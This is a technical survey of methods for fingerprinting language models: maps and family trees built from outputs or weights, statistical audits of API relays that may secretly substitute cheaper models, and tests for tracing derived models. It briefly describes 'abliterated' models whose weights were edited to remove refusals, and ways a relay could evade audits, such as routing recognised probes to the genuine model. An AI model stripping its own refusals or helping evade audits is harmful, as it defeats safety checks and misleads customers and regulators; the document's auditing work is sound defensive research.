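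For example, if the differences on four passages are 0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and −0.3, their variance is 0.05 and the estimated KL divergence is 0.025. Adding 5 to all four differences doesn't change the estimate. This helps because models trained on the Pile assign its passages inflated probabilities, and subtracting the averages removes the uniform part of that inflation.

The derivation assumes that the two models are close to each other and to the source of the passages. That holds for Llama-3-8B and a re-uploaded copy, which are 0.003 apart, and is plausible for Llama-3-8B and a fine-tuned version, which are 7 apart. But Google's CodeGemma-2B is 1,655 from its nearest neighbour, and distances that large are safer to use for ranking than as literal KL divergences.

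The paper compared the approximation with KL divergences computed token by token for Llama 2 and its chat version, and found a correlation of 0.893 across passages. Across pairs drawn from 287 models that share a tokenizer, the correlation was 0.904. This second test compared one approximation with another, because the exact KL divergence between two models' distributions over whole texts is hard to compute.

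On the map, models of the same type form clusters, and coding models occupy their own compact region. Fingerprinting a 7-billion-parameter model took about ten minutes on one GPU. Adding a model doesn't require running the others again, although the tester still has to compute the new model's distance to each one. The 10,000 coordinates are redundant, since 82 dimensions capture 95% of the variation.

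Two later papers extend the method. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) also maps models partway through training, and treats each network up to a given layer as a separate model. Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*, map 552 models using the probability each assigns to fixed responses given their prompts. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompts, or repeating each prompt, moved the models in consistent directions, and making both changes moved them by roughly the sum of the two shifts. A model's place on the map therefore depends on the deployment configuration as well as the weights.

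They also tried the difference log p(y|x) − log p(y), which measures how much the prompt raises the probability of the response. This difference can give clues about training data. For three models trained on the Tulu3 dataset, its average was 2.4 to 34.3 higher than for their base models on Tulu3, and lower on another dataset, Infinity-Instruct. The evidence from a model trained on Infinity-Instruct is weaker, since its average rose by only 0.4 on that dataset.

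All these maps require the probability that each model assigns to text the tester supplies. The strongest commercial services don't return enough information to calculate these probabilities, so an index that includes them has to use text sampled from the models.

### Trees from sampled text

Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, build family trees from text with a distance borrowed from population genetics. A prompt g plays the role of a gene, and each possible continuation a is a variant of that gene. For two models with answer distributions P and Q, the similarity and distance are

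S = Σ P(a|g) Q(a|g) / √(Σ P(a|g)² · Σ Q(a|g)²), D = −log S

where the sums run over all prompts and continuations. For models A and B in the worked example, S = 0.38/√(0.54 × 0.36) = 0.86 and D = 0.15.

The probe set is 128 unfinished lines of mathematics or code, and each model continues each line 32 times, for 4,096 queries. Because models split text into tokens differently, Yax and colleagues compare the first four characters of each continuation. With too few samples, even similar models rarely produce the same continuation, so all models look unrelated.

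Neighbour joining, a standard algorithm, turns the distances into a tree by repeatedly merging the two models or groups that are closest after allowing for their distances from everything else. Yax and colleagues applied it to 111 open and 45 closed models, and the branches largely matched the known families. They put most of the closed models in a separate tree because chat services add text around the prompt, which changes the probe.

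Their strictest check used nine Mistral models whose ancestry the developers had disclosed. From the five that had no descendants in the group, the method recovered the true tree with mathematics prompts but misplaced the root with code prompts. Five models can form 105 rooted trees, so the mathematics result is unlikely to be luck, but it covers only one family. Neighbour joining also assumes that common ancestors are extinct, as they usually are in biology. Mistral 7B is still in the collection, so the algorithm draws it at the tip of a branch beside its own fine-tuned versions.

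### LLM DNA and its successors

In *LLM DNA*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared models by the meaning of their whole replies. They gave 600 prompts, 100 from each of six benchmarks, to each of 305 open models from 153 organizations. A sentence-embedding model turned every reply into a vector. They joined each model's 600 vectors end to end and used a random projection to shrink the result to 128 numbers, the model's "DNA".

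A random projection multiplies a long vector by a matrix of random numbers. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, this approximately preserves all the distances within a finite collection, and the number of dimensions needed grows only with the logarithm of the collection's size. Wu and colleagues use the lemma to prove that some DNA exists for which

c₁ · d(f, g) ≤ ‖DNA(f) − DNA(g)‖ ≤ c₂ · d(f, g)

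where d is the distance between the models as functions and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. In other words, models with similar functions have similar DNA and the reverse. Despite the name, the theorem doesn't mention ancestry.

A test for ancestry used 83 pairs of models documented as related on Hugging Face and 83 random pairs, with a classifier trained to separate them. On held-out pairs, the classifier's AUC was 0.979, or 0.992 with a different embedding model, compared with 0.788 for PhyloLM. Prompts made of random words worked about as well as benchmark questions, with an AUC of 0.987.

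The test was fairly easy because two models drawn at random usually come from different families. When Wu and colleagues used only models with the same Qwen tokenizer, accuracy fell from 92–93% to 83–87%. Each test set also contained only about 33 pairs.

Hugging Face's records are incomplete, so some of the classifier's apparent mistakes may be correct. Wu and colleagues list 15 false positives as examples of undocumented relationships. Many pair a Qwen2.5 model with a Qwen3 model. These models belong to the same family, but that does not show that either descends from the other. Others pair models from different developers, such as Falcon-7B-Instruct with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and the table gives no independent evidence that these are related.

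Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems. Its DNA moved by 0.69 after 10 examples and by only 0.80 after 10,000. Part of the initial jump may be noise, because the replies were sampled, so two runs of the unmodified model would also differ.

A 2026 successor, by Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *ABLE*, records which words of a question influence the model's probability for each answer. This can separate models that give the same answer for different reasons. Its main version needs gradients, and therefore the weights, though a black-box version that alters the input separated eight Llama-2 models in a similar way. Wang and colleagues mapped 239 models with 1,200 multiple-choice questions and then predicted which pairs had a documented relationship:

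| Method | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| PhyloLM | 70% | 0.893 |
| Log-likelihood vectors | 72% | 0.891 |
| UTS | 82% | 0.911 |
| ABLE | 87% | 0.906 |

ABLE had the best accuracy, but its AUC was no better than that of UTS, another baseline. PhyloLM's AUC was 0.893 in this test and 0.788 in Wu and colleagues' test, so scores from different collections of pairs are not comparable.

### Indexes built from weights

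Fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights and usually changes them only slightly. The neurons stay in the same order, so within a family the tester can compare raw weights without correcting for parameter symmetries. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024) compare weights this way in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* to reconstruct a model tree, in which each model except the root has one parent.

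One weight-based method averages the distance between corresponding layers of two models. In a tree of 21 models, this distance correlated at 0.99 with the number of parent–child steps between models. Models fine-tuned with low-rank adapters need a different measure, the rank of the difference between their weight matrices. A rank-8 adapter changes each matrix by at most rank 8, while two such models with the same parent can differ by rank 16. The differences between parents and their children therefore tend to have the lowest ranks.

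Distance doesn't reveal which model is the parent. For that, Horwitz and colleagues use kurtosis, a measure of how many extreme values a layer's weights contain:

kurtosis = E[(w − μ)⁴] / (E[(w − μ)²])²

where w is a weight and μ is the layer's mean. They found that kurtosis tends to rise during general pre-training and fall during specialised fine-tuning. Suppose models A, B and C have kurtosis 9, 7 and 6, the distances A–B and B–C are 1, and A–C is 2. The likely history is that B came from A and C came from B. For larger collections, an algorithm finds the tree with the lowest total distance, with a penalty for edges that run against the kurtosis. The tester has to know which kind of training produced each model. The jump from distances to ancestry is much better founded than in PhyloLM, whose distance is symmetric and can't show which model came first.

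The main limitation is that a tree can contain only one architecture, and models with the same architecture can still belong to different trees. The vision models DINO and MAE, for example, share an architecture but have separate roots. Even so, *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts* found that 20 trees covered half of a set of about 250,000 Hugging Face models with known pre-training.

A model atlas is a broader graph that also allows merged models with several parents. In *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) drew one with about 63,000 Hugging Face models. They took the connections from documentation, but fewer than 30% of models on the site have a documented parent, so most of the atlas is missing. To fill it in, they suggest comparing weights only within groups where symmetries don't interfere, or using the models' responses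 to probe inputs. For *Model Maps* (2026), researchers also relied on documents, reading the technical reports of 15 model families and recording by hand the earlier models and other materials that each family depended on.

| Index | Data for each model | Models it can place together | Collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood map | Probabilities of 10,000 passages | Language models of any architecture | 1,018 |
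| PhyloLM | 4,096 short samples | Text generators with comparable prompting | 156, in two trees |
| LLM DNA | 600 replies | Any text generators | 305 |
| Weight-based tree | All the weights | Models with one architecture and one root | Over 500, in several trees |
| Model atlas | Documented parents | Any models with documentation | About 63,000 |

Weight-based trees don't require running the models, but every comparison uses all the weights of both models. The 305 models in Wu and colleagues' study take up about 20 terabytes, while their DNA vectors would fit in 160 kilobytes. A collection of a million models has 500 billion pairs, and comparing them all is far more practical with 128 numbers per model than with billions. Most of the computation for an output index goes into running each model once.

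### Similar behaviour without common descent

Unrelated models often behave alike. For *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) sent 96 requests for one-word answers to 105 language models from more than 20 labs, repeating each request eight times. When asked to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of all replies. Two random replies in one of these categories match at least 64% of the time, so a match is very weak evidence that two models are related. Even models that avoided the most common answer mostly chose the same alternative.

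Heavily post-trained assistants from the major labs gave the responses most similar to those of other models. Qiao and colleagues also found that distances between model families shrank over time. A threshold calibrated on older models could therefore flag a new, independent model as a copy.

Shared training data can have the same effect. In Yax and colleagues' tree, the OPT, Pythia and Falcon families overlap, and some of their models were trained on versions of the same web collection, Common Crawl. Specialisation also has this effect. The nearest neighbour of Google's CodeGemma-2B on the log-likelihood map is a coding model from DeepSeek, and ABLE places the mathematics models Llemma-34B and DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct close together.

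A test of whether a suspect model was derived from another should use control models that resemble the suspect in training data, purpose and release date. A small distance between raw weights is much stronger evidence of descent than similar behaviour, because networks trained from separate random starts almost never arrange their neurons in the same order. But a large distance doesn't show that the models are independent, because someone who copied the weights may have reordered the neurons.

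## Checking which language model is behind an API

Customers have the most reason to doubt which language model they are getting when they use a relay. Relays are resellers that forward requests to the developer's official API, often at a discount or in countries the developer doesn't serve. A relay can increase its profit by answering some or all requests with a cheaper model. It can also switch models partway through a conversation. Later turns cost the most because the customer's software resends the whole conversation with each new message. Tian (2026) calculates in *Contagious Fingerprints* that a relay that switches after the fourth of eight turns saves 52% to 61% of the bill.

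### Tests on whole replies

Two tests from 2024 are the usual starting point. LLMmap, by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, sends eight purpose-built prompts and compares the replies with a database of known models. According to Bruckner's summary, it could distinguish 42 model versions. Model Equality Testing (MET), by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, samples replies from the suspect endpoint and from a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether both sets could come from the same distribution. It uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) with a kernel that compares two texts character by character. Gao and colleagues used MET to audit commercial Llama endpoints.

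LLMmap in its basic form returns the closest model in its database, even if the right one isn't there. MET can reject the claimed model but can't identify its replacement.

In *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues at CISPA, a German centre for information security, used both tests on relays. They began with code from papers at two 2024 conferences and searched GitHub for other projects that used the same relay addresses. They found 17 relays in the code of 187 papers. Only one relay had a valid company registration, and four had shut down by the time they wrote the paper.

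They tested three of the 17 in depth, labelled A, E and H, with eight models each. LLMmap named the wrong model for 11 of these 24 endpoints, or 45.83%:

| Model sold | Relay | Closest match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | A, E | GLM-4-9B |
| GPT-5-mini | H | GPT-5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | A | GPT-4o |
| GPT-4o-mini | H | Qwen2.5-7B |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | A, E | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | A, H | DeepSeek-Chat |
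| DeepSeek-Chat | A | DeepSeek-V3-0324 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | H | Gemma-2-9B |

Some of these matches suggest that a relay is saving money. For example, Relay A's DeepSeek-Reasoner resembled a model that doesn't reason, and it scored 39 percentage points below the official version on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Other matches are less plausible. A relay has no reason to give GPT-5 to customers who pay for GPT-5-mini, so LLMmap may have confused two closely related models. The GPT-5 endpoints are also unlikely to have been running GLM-4-9B, which has only 9 billion parameters, because their AIME scores were just 2 to 8 points below the official ones. Those relays may have served a model outside the database, or GPT-5 with different settings.

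The number of real substitutions among the 11 depends on LLMmap's false-positive rate. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues measured this rate on six endpoints of their own, half of them honest. LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions, while MET wrongly flagged 4.67% and missed 18.67%. At a 3% rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce about one false flag. But Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *KBF* that LLMmap flagged 5 of 16 honest endpoints. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce seven or eight false flags. The audit is therefore much better evidence that some relays substitute models than of how often they do.

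A correct match doesn't guarantee good service either. LLMmap recognised Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three relays, yet the model's accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% through the relays and 84% through Google. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suspect that the relays ran the right model with its reasoning switched off or cut short. They also found no relation between a relay's price and its loss of accuracy.

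### One-word answers

Bruckner's test needs much less text because it uses 40 requests for one-word answers. When he asked in English for a random number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o mostly answered 42, 37 or 57. Claude Sonnet 5 tended to answer 47 and Llama 3.3 tended to answer 53, while Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times. Across the 165 models, the median Jensen–Shannon divergence was 0.140 between two halves of one model's answers and 0.463 between answers from different models.

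The error rate falls quickly over the first few probes, then more slowly. The table uses 15 requests per probe, the same number used to make each fingerprint in his test.

| Probes | Requests | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 23.3% |
| 4 | 60 | 13.2% |
| 8 | 120 | 10.6% |
| 16 | 240 | 9.5% |
| 32 | 480 | 8.4% |
| 40 | 600 | 7.3% |

The same fingerprints contain some information about ancestry. Bruckner guessed each model's family from its nearest neighbour and was right 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance. He had grouped 17 models from unrelated developers as "other", and he placed only one of these correctly. Without them, he was right about 66% of the time. He correctly identified 19 of 21 GPT models but only 7 of 12 Llama models. Further training can hide a model's origin. Nvidia made one of its Nemotron models from Llama 3.3, but its fingerprint is closer to those of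 several Qwen models than to that of any Llama.

The most striking anomaly was Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model. Its distance from an open-weight Qwen3 model was 0.141, about the same as the distance between two halves of one model's answers. Bruckner presents this as a statistical finding, not an accusation, because the answers don't show how the resemblance came about.

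Distances grow when the reference and the suspect run on different providers' systems. For 34 pairs of providers serving the same model, the median distance was 0.227, and the AUC fell from 0.971 to 0.880. Ten of the pairs were further apart than the closest 5% of different-model pairs. Bruckner overstates this result by writing that these ten differ more than two distinct models typically do, since the 5th percentile marks unusually similar models. Even GPT-4 on Microsoft's Azure and on OpenAI's own service were 0.392 apart. A threshold strict enough to exclude most other models would therefore reject some providers that may well be honest.

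*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses similar evidence but reports a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both endpoints had the same response distribution. The method tests each probe separately and combines the results, giving most weight to the probes with the clearest differences. An audit uses five probes and 250 requests, and costs 0.3 to 4.8 cents for the four models priced in the paper.

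### Facts near the edge of a model's knowledge

Knowledge-Boundary Fingerprinting (KBF), Fang and colleagues' method, uses factual questions with numerical answers. Most models agree on well-known facts, and a model contradicts itself on very obscure ones. KBF therefore uses questions between these extremes, which a model keeps answering the same way, right or wrong, while other models often answer differently. In a test with four models, each repeated its own earlier answers to such questions 84% to 93% of the time, and the other models gave those answers 44% to 79% of the time.

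The method works as follows:

1. Ask the reference model to list items in some field with a number for each, and turn every item into a question.
2. Ask each question again with different prompts and sampling settings, and keep it only if the answer never changes.
3. Put the surviving questions to the reference once more and count the changed answers. From this count, compute p₀, a 99% upper confidence bound on the reference's rate of disagreement with itself.
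4. Put the questions to the suspect and count the mismatches. Reject the suspect if a model with mismatch rate p₀ would produce that many or more less than 5% of the time.

For GPT-5.4, 317 questions remained, and the reference changed its answer to five of them (1.6%). This gives p₀ ≈ 4.1%, and the test rejects a suspect with 20 or more mismatches. The calculation treats the questions as independent, although questions from the same field may not be.

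Fang and colleagues tested KBF on 16 commercial models. They counted a substitution as economically relevant if the substitute was in the same price tier as the model sold or a cheaper one. KBF detected all 155 of these substitutions and rejected none of the 16 honest controls. With only 16 controls, the false-positive rate could still be as high as 17%. Another 28 honest controls passed in September 2026, which lowers that limit to about 7%. The later tests included GPT-6 Astra, at $0.67 per audit. Bruckner's method can't cover that model.

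In a field test of 28 endpoints on six relay platforms, KBF flagged seven endpoints, six of them for Claude models. Seven platforms sold Claude Opus 4.6 at two prices, and KBF flagged the cheaper version on five of them and the more expensive version on one. This is consistent with the CISPA finding about price, which came from comparing different models and relays. On a single platform, a low price for the same model may still be a warning sign.

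### Substitution on some requests only

A relay that replaces a fraction ε of its replies has the response distribution

Q = (1 − ε)P + εR

where P is the distribution of the model it sells and R that of the substitute. Most replies are then genuine, and the tester has to find evidence in the rest. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, work out how many queries this takes. Their method, IRIS, requests short random strings, such as eight random digits, and a classifier scores how unusual each string is for the model sold. A string whose score exceeds a threshold counts as a "tell".

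Suppose the genuine model never produces a tell and the substitute does so with probability q. Each query then yields a tell with probability εq, and the chance of seeing none in m queries is (1 − εq)^m, which is at most e^(−εqm). To keep the chance of a miss below δ, the tester needs about

m = ln(1/δ) / (εq)

queries. Halving ε doubles the cost. But if the genuine model sometimes produces tells too, a single tell proves nothing, and the tester has to show that there are too many. The excess is proportional to ε, while random variation in the observed share of tells shrinks only as 1/√m, so m has to grow as 1/ε².

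The two calculated columns in the next table assume that the substitute produces tells in 60% of replies and that both error rates are 5%. The last column gives the median number of queries IRIS took to reach an AUC of 0.95 on pairs of commercial models. This criterion differs from the one in the calculations, so only the rate of growth is comparable.

| Share replaced | Genuine model never produces tells | Genuine model produces tells in 20% of replies | Measured with IRIS |
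|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 13 | 80 | 8 |
| 20% | 25 | 300 | 16 |
| 10% | 50 | 1,200 | 32 |
| 5% | 100 | 4,500 | 64 |

The measured number of queries doubles each time ε halves, as in the favourable case. But in a full audit, the tester also has to estimate how often the genuine model produces tells, and Zhang, Zhang and Qin let the number of queries grow as 1/ε² to keep false positives down. With 80 queries and ε = 30%, their audit detected 85% of substitutions and wrongly flagged 1.7% of honest endpoints. The 85% figure covers 218 of 272 model pairs, excluding the 54 hardest to tell apart.

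The share of tells also gives an estimate of ε. If tells make up 20% of the genuine model's replies, 60% of the substitute's and 32% of the relay's, then ε = (0.32 − 0.20)/(0.60 − 0.20) = 30%. A tester who doesn't know the substitute can set the substitute's share to 100%, which gives a lower bound of 15% for ε.

KBF can also detect partial substitution. In simulations with two rounds of questions, it reached a 95% detection rate once the relay sent 15% to 34% of requests to a budget model, or 22% to 55% to a model of the same class. All these figures assume that the relay chooses which requests to divert without regard to their content. If the relay recognises the probes and sends them to the genuine model, the tester sees ε = 0 no matter what share of customers' requests the relay diverts.

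### Why honest providers fail

MET tests whether two distributions are equal. If a provider adds a system prompt, the distribution of replies changes and the test correctly rejects equality, but this doesn't show that the provider serves a different model. Differences in sampling settings or numerical precision can lead to the same mistaken conclusion.

Fang and colleagues measured the problem with five models under six configurations, which varied the role prompt, the temperature and whether the prompt included retrieved documents. ZeroPrint, the method in *Reading Between the Lines*, measures how a model's replies change when the tester slightly alters a prompt.

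| Test | Honest endpoints flagged, of 30 | Substitutions detected, of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| KBF | 0 | 60 |
| IRIS | 6 | 48 |
| LLMmap | 19 | 46 |
| ZeroPrint | 23 | 45 |
| MET | 29 | 60 |

MET's perfect detection means little here because it flagged nearly everything. The comparison favours KBF, since KBF's developers ran it and had already discarded questions whose answers changed with the configuration. In their basic test, which left the configuration unchanged, MET flagged only one of 16 honest endpoints.

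When Zhang, Zhang and Qin used IRIS to compare providers of the same open-weight model, it distinguished 14 of 15 pairs. They attribute this to quantization and differences in low-level software. Statistics can't settle whether a quantized copy is still the model that the customer bought, because that depends on what the provider promised.

One remedy is to calibrate the test on many honest configurations instead of one. *API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, does this for models with public weights. The tester runs the claimed model locally and computes, for each reply from the suspect,

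z = Σₜ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σₜ σₜ²)

Here sₜ is the surprisal of token t, the negative logarithm of the probability that the claimed model gives it. Hₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance sₜ would have if the claimed model had generated the token. A high z means the reply contains tokens the claimed model would rarely generate.

A different temperature or system prompt tends to shift the scores of all replies together, while partial substitution adds a few replies with very high scores. The method therefore finds the temperature at which the average z is closest to zero, then counts the replies with z above 3. It flags the endpoint if the count exceeds the 95th percentile for every one of 16 to 19 honest configurations. On 26 real endpoints that appeared honest, the false-positive rate was at most 6.9%.

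Detection depends heavily on the substitute. These are the detection rates for Qwen3.8-27B with 200 requests and replies of up to 30 tokens:

| Substitute | 5% replaced | 10% replaced | 25% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside provider | 9% | 33% | 73% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 23% | 73% | 98% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 29% | 83% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 76% | 100% | 100% |

Longer replies and default settings usually made detection easier. The exception was Qwen3.6-27B from its developer's own platform, which the test never detected at 10% replacement, even with 400 requests. MET had no power against 10% replacement when the researchers calibrated it on the same range of honest configurations. Tolerating honest variation therefore makes substitution harder to detect, and can hide it completely when the substitute is a close relative of the model sold.

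Another remedy is to record something that the configuration hardly affects. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's choice of tool. Many models can call outside software, such as a calendar or an email program, and some services return only the call, without any text. Each of the 20 probes offers several tools that would do the job equally well, for example Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo for sending a message. The tester shuffles the order of the tools and records 50 choices per probe, which takes 1,000 requests in total.

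The distance between two endpoints is the sum of squared differences between their choice frequencies. To find out how large a distance chance alone would produce, the tester pools the two sets of choices for each probe, randomly splits them back into two sets and recomputes the distance, repeating this 1,000 times. The tester rejects the suspect if the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones.

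AgentProv distinguished all 630 pairs of 36 open-weight models. When the researchers added system prompts to honest endpoints, it wrongly flagged 7%, compared with 67% for MET and 53% for RUT, which ranks the suspect's replies among those of a reference model. These rates come from only five models. AgentProv also doesn't work on endpoints that don't support tools.

Hidden configurations also make it harder to identify a model from a list of candidates. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) addresses this by building probes from the suspect's own replies. The tester first asks a question in the service's field, such as medicine, to avoid a refusal, then puts the same question to each candidate model, has the candidates continue the suspect's reply, and asks follow-up questions about it. The hidden system prompt has already influenced that reply, so the candidates work from text that reflects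 the prompt. With 27 candidates and 18 system prompts, AdaptPrint ranked the correct model first 80.6% of the time, 32.5 percentage points better than the baseline.

### When a conversation changes hands

Conversation history can mislead a test in both directions. Tian had models continue eight-turn conversations whose first four turns came from another model, and trained a text classifier to recognise which model wrote each reply. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of genuine replies, the classifier detected 97% of DeepSeek's replies when DeepSeek had written the whole conversation, but only 72% when DeepSeek took over from Claude Sonnet. For Claude Haiku, a cheaper model from the same company as Sonnet, detection fell from 87% to 54%. The effect was much weaker when the first model was GPT-6.1 Sol, with detection of DeepSeek falling from 98% to 92%.

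The second model picks up the style of the first. The switch moved the classifier's score towards the first model by 6.5 logits on average. Having a third model paraphrase the earlier turns reduced this shift by 2.7 to 4.3 logits, depending on the paraphrasing model. Rewriting the turns in another model's style shifted the continuation towards that model instead. Copying doesn't explain the effect, since only 1.3% of DeepSeek's eight-word sequences also occurred in the history.

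Retraining the classifier on conversations in which the model had been switched raised detection of DeepSeek from 72% to 83%. Detection of MiniMax M3, which was not in the training data, stayed at 55%, so a tester would have to know the substitute beforehand for retraining to help.

Random-number probes detected every substitute, with or without a switch, but they can also flag a genuine model because its answers change in a long conversation. Asked for a random digit, Gemma answered 3 in 94% of fresh conversations and 7 in 77% of long ones. A tester who compared long conversations with a reference from fresh conversations would flag the genuine Gemma every time and the genuine Claude Sonnet 28% of the time. For each of the nine genuine models Tian tested, MET rejected the model in 55% to 100% of repetitions. KBF flagged only 3% of sessions with genuine models under its own decision rule,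 but Tian tried it on just two models.

Both failures come from comparing a reply that depends on the history with a reference that doesn't. Tian's remedy, Lineup, gives the reference the same history. At each audited turn, the tester sends the conversation so far to the official API m times and scores all the replies, including the relay's, for their resemblance to the claimed model. Ignoring ties, the relay's reply gets the value

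u = (number of reference replies with a lower score + V) / (m + 1)

where V is a random number between 0 and 1. If the relay is honest, its reply is one more draw from the same distribution as the references. Every rank is then equally likely, and u is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever scoring method the tester uses. The test therefore needs no threshold from earlier data.

With m = 4, a reply that scores below all the references has a u between 0 and 0.2. One such reply can't be strong evidence by itself, since u falls below 0.05 at most a quarter of the time even if the relay's reply always scores lowest. The tester therefore combines several turns by computing −2 Σ ln u. For four turns, the test rejects the relay if this value exceeds 15.5. Four u values of 0.1 give 18.4, so the test would reject the relay.

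In tests on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, with six pairs of claimed and substitute models, Lineup had a false-positive rate of 5.6% and detected 81% of substitutions after four audited turns. Reasoning can't be switched off in these models, so the tester set it to the same low level for the relay and the references. An audit takes 16 official API calls and costs about $0.45 for Sonnet. The relay can't recognise an audit because the audited turns are ordinary conversation.

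Much of the benefit comes from having a matching reference. Tian set a classifier's threshold using honest conversations from the same period and configuration, and it detected 77% of substitutions, but few testers have such data. On the same sessions, a version of Lineup that uses MMD on text embeddings detected every substitution, with a false-positive rate of 5%.

The references also have to be collected at about the same time as the relay's replies. In an earlier run, Tian collected them two to four days later, and the test rejected 3 of 24 honest Sonnet sessions. A relay that knows the scoring method can generate eight replies with the substitute model and return the one most like the claimed model's. In tests with open-weight models, this lowered detection from 90% to 78% but multiplied the relay's output costs by eight.

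### Identifying the configuration itself

A regulator may want a test that is sensitive to a model's configuration, because a model found safe with one system prompt may not be safe with another. In *FLIPS*, Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026) therefore try to identify an "instance", which is the combination of weights, system prompt and sampling settings. They made 237 instances from 25 open-weight models by varying the temperature and system prompt, and for some models also the precision. Five instances were "abliterated", meaning their weights had been edited to stop the model from refusing harmful requests.

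FLIPS uses nearly the same probe as IRIS, a request for a random sequence of two symbols. Richardeau and colleagues want to detect temperature changes, which Zhang, Zhang and Qin treat as irrelevant. They compute 57 statistics for each sequence, including the results of standard tests for random-number generators, and train a classifier on them. The sequences are informative because the model usually gives one symbol a clearly higher probability than the other. For most pairs of symbols, the two probabilities were similar at fewer than a quarter of the steps, so small changes in the configuration can alter the pattern.

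With 32 queries, FLIPS identified the right instance 77% of the time, while an adapted version of LLMmap reached at most 33%. LLMmap usually labels an abliterated model as the original. That label is correct for an owner looking for copies, but it would mislead a regulator who had approved only the original.

The configuration is generally harder to identify than the model. In *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), a classifier identified the model behind a conversation with 98% accuracy and chose between two system prompts with 91.4% accuracy. Recognising that a configuration is new is harder still. When 10% of the instances were missing from its reference collection, FLIPS flagged 41% of the missing ones as unknown, but 77% of all the instances it flagged were in the collection.

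## Tracing derived models from outputs and from weights

Someone who takes a model without permission will usually change it before using it. A tester can still look for similarities to the original in the new model's weights and behaviour. In *SoK*, a systematic survey of language-model fingerprinting, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) count a suspect model as derived if it inherits a substantial part of the reference model's learned parameters, and with them its behaviour. Under that definition, a student distilled into fresh weights is not derived from its teacher, however closely it imitates the teacher.

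### What each modification changes

The table shows three invented weights, originally (0.31, −0.08, 0.52), after each of five modifications. The cosine is 1 if the new weights are proportional to the old ones.

| Modification | New weights | Cosine with the original | Effect on outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning moves each weight slightly | (0.32, −0.09, 0.50) | 0.999 | Answers change most on the new material, and style may change everywhere |
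| Quantization rounds to multiples of 0.25 | (0.25, 0, 0.50) | 0.989 | Probabilities shift slightly |
| Pruning deletes the smallest weight | (0.31, 0, 0.52) | 0.991 | Quality drops unless more training follows |
| Merging averages with a sibling, (0.29, −0.06, 0.56) | (0.30, −0.07, 0.54) | 0.999 | Behaviour blends that of the parents |
| Distillation trains a separate student | (−0.44, 0.27, 0.05) | −0.42 | Answers move towards the teacher's |

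The student's cosine could have had any value because it was computed from only three weights. Across millions of weights, matrices from separately trained models normally have a cosine close to 0, so even a heavily fine-tuned copy has a noticeably higher cosine.

Pruning is harder to trace from weights than the cosine similarity between the original and pruned weights suggests. Developers often delete whole neurons or layers, and the two models' weights then no longer line up entry by entry. Quantization barely changes the model's function, but it can make outputs harder to compare, because a single different token early in a reply can change the rest of the text.

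Distillation can give a model two origins. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B started from the weights of Qwen2.5-14B and learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Weight-based analysis should trace it to Qwen2.5-14B, while black-box fingerprinting may match its answers to DeepSeek-R1's, and both results would be correct.

### SetPrint: comparing changes in the replies

Since unrelated models often give similar replies, some methods look at how the replies change when the tester alters the probe. ZeroPrint, the method in *Reading Between the Lines*, does this but condenses each model's changes into a summary before comparing them. Han, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SetPrint*, compare the changes one by one:

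1. Take four coding problems and cut each to its first 20 words.
2. Make four altered versions of each by swapping neighbouring letters in five words.
3. Send all 20 probes to both models ten times, which takes 200 replies per model. Convert every reply to a vector with a sentence-embedding model and average the ten vectors for each probe.
4. Subtract the average vector for the original problem from the one for each altered version, and scale the difference to length 1. This gives 16 response changes per model.
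5. Subtract each model's mean change from all its changes.
6. Multiply the changes that the same alteration caused in the two models, and average the products.

If rᵢ is the reference model's change for alteration i, sᵢ is the suspect's, and r̄ and s̄ are their means, the score is

τ = (1/16) Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄) · (sᵢ − s̄)

The tester declares the suspect derived if τ is above a threshold. Step 5 removes whatever a model does in response to every alteration. Suppose there are only two alterations and the reference model's changes are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Three invented suspects would score as follows:

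| Suspect's changes | Average product without step 5 | τ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1), the same as the reference | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| (0.71, 0.71) both times | 0.71 | 0 |
| (0, 1) and (1, 0), the reverse of the reference | 0 | −0.50 |

The second suspect might be a model that always comments on the spelling. Without centring, it scores fairly high, even though its changes contain no information about which alteration caused them.

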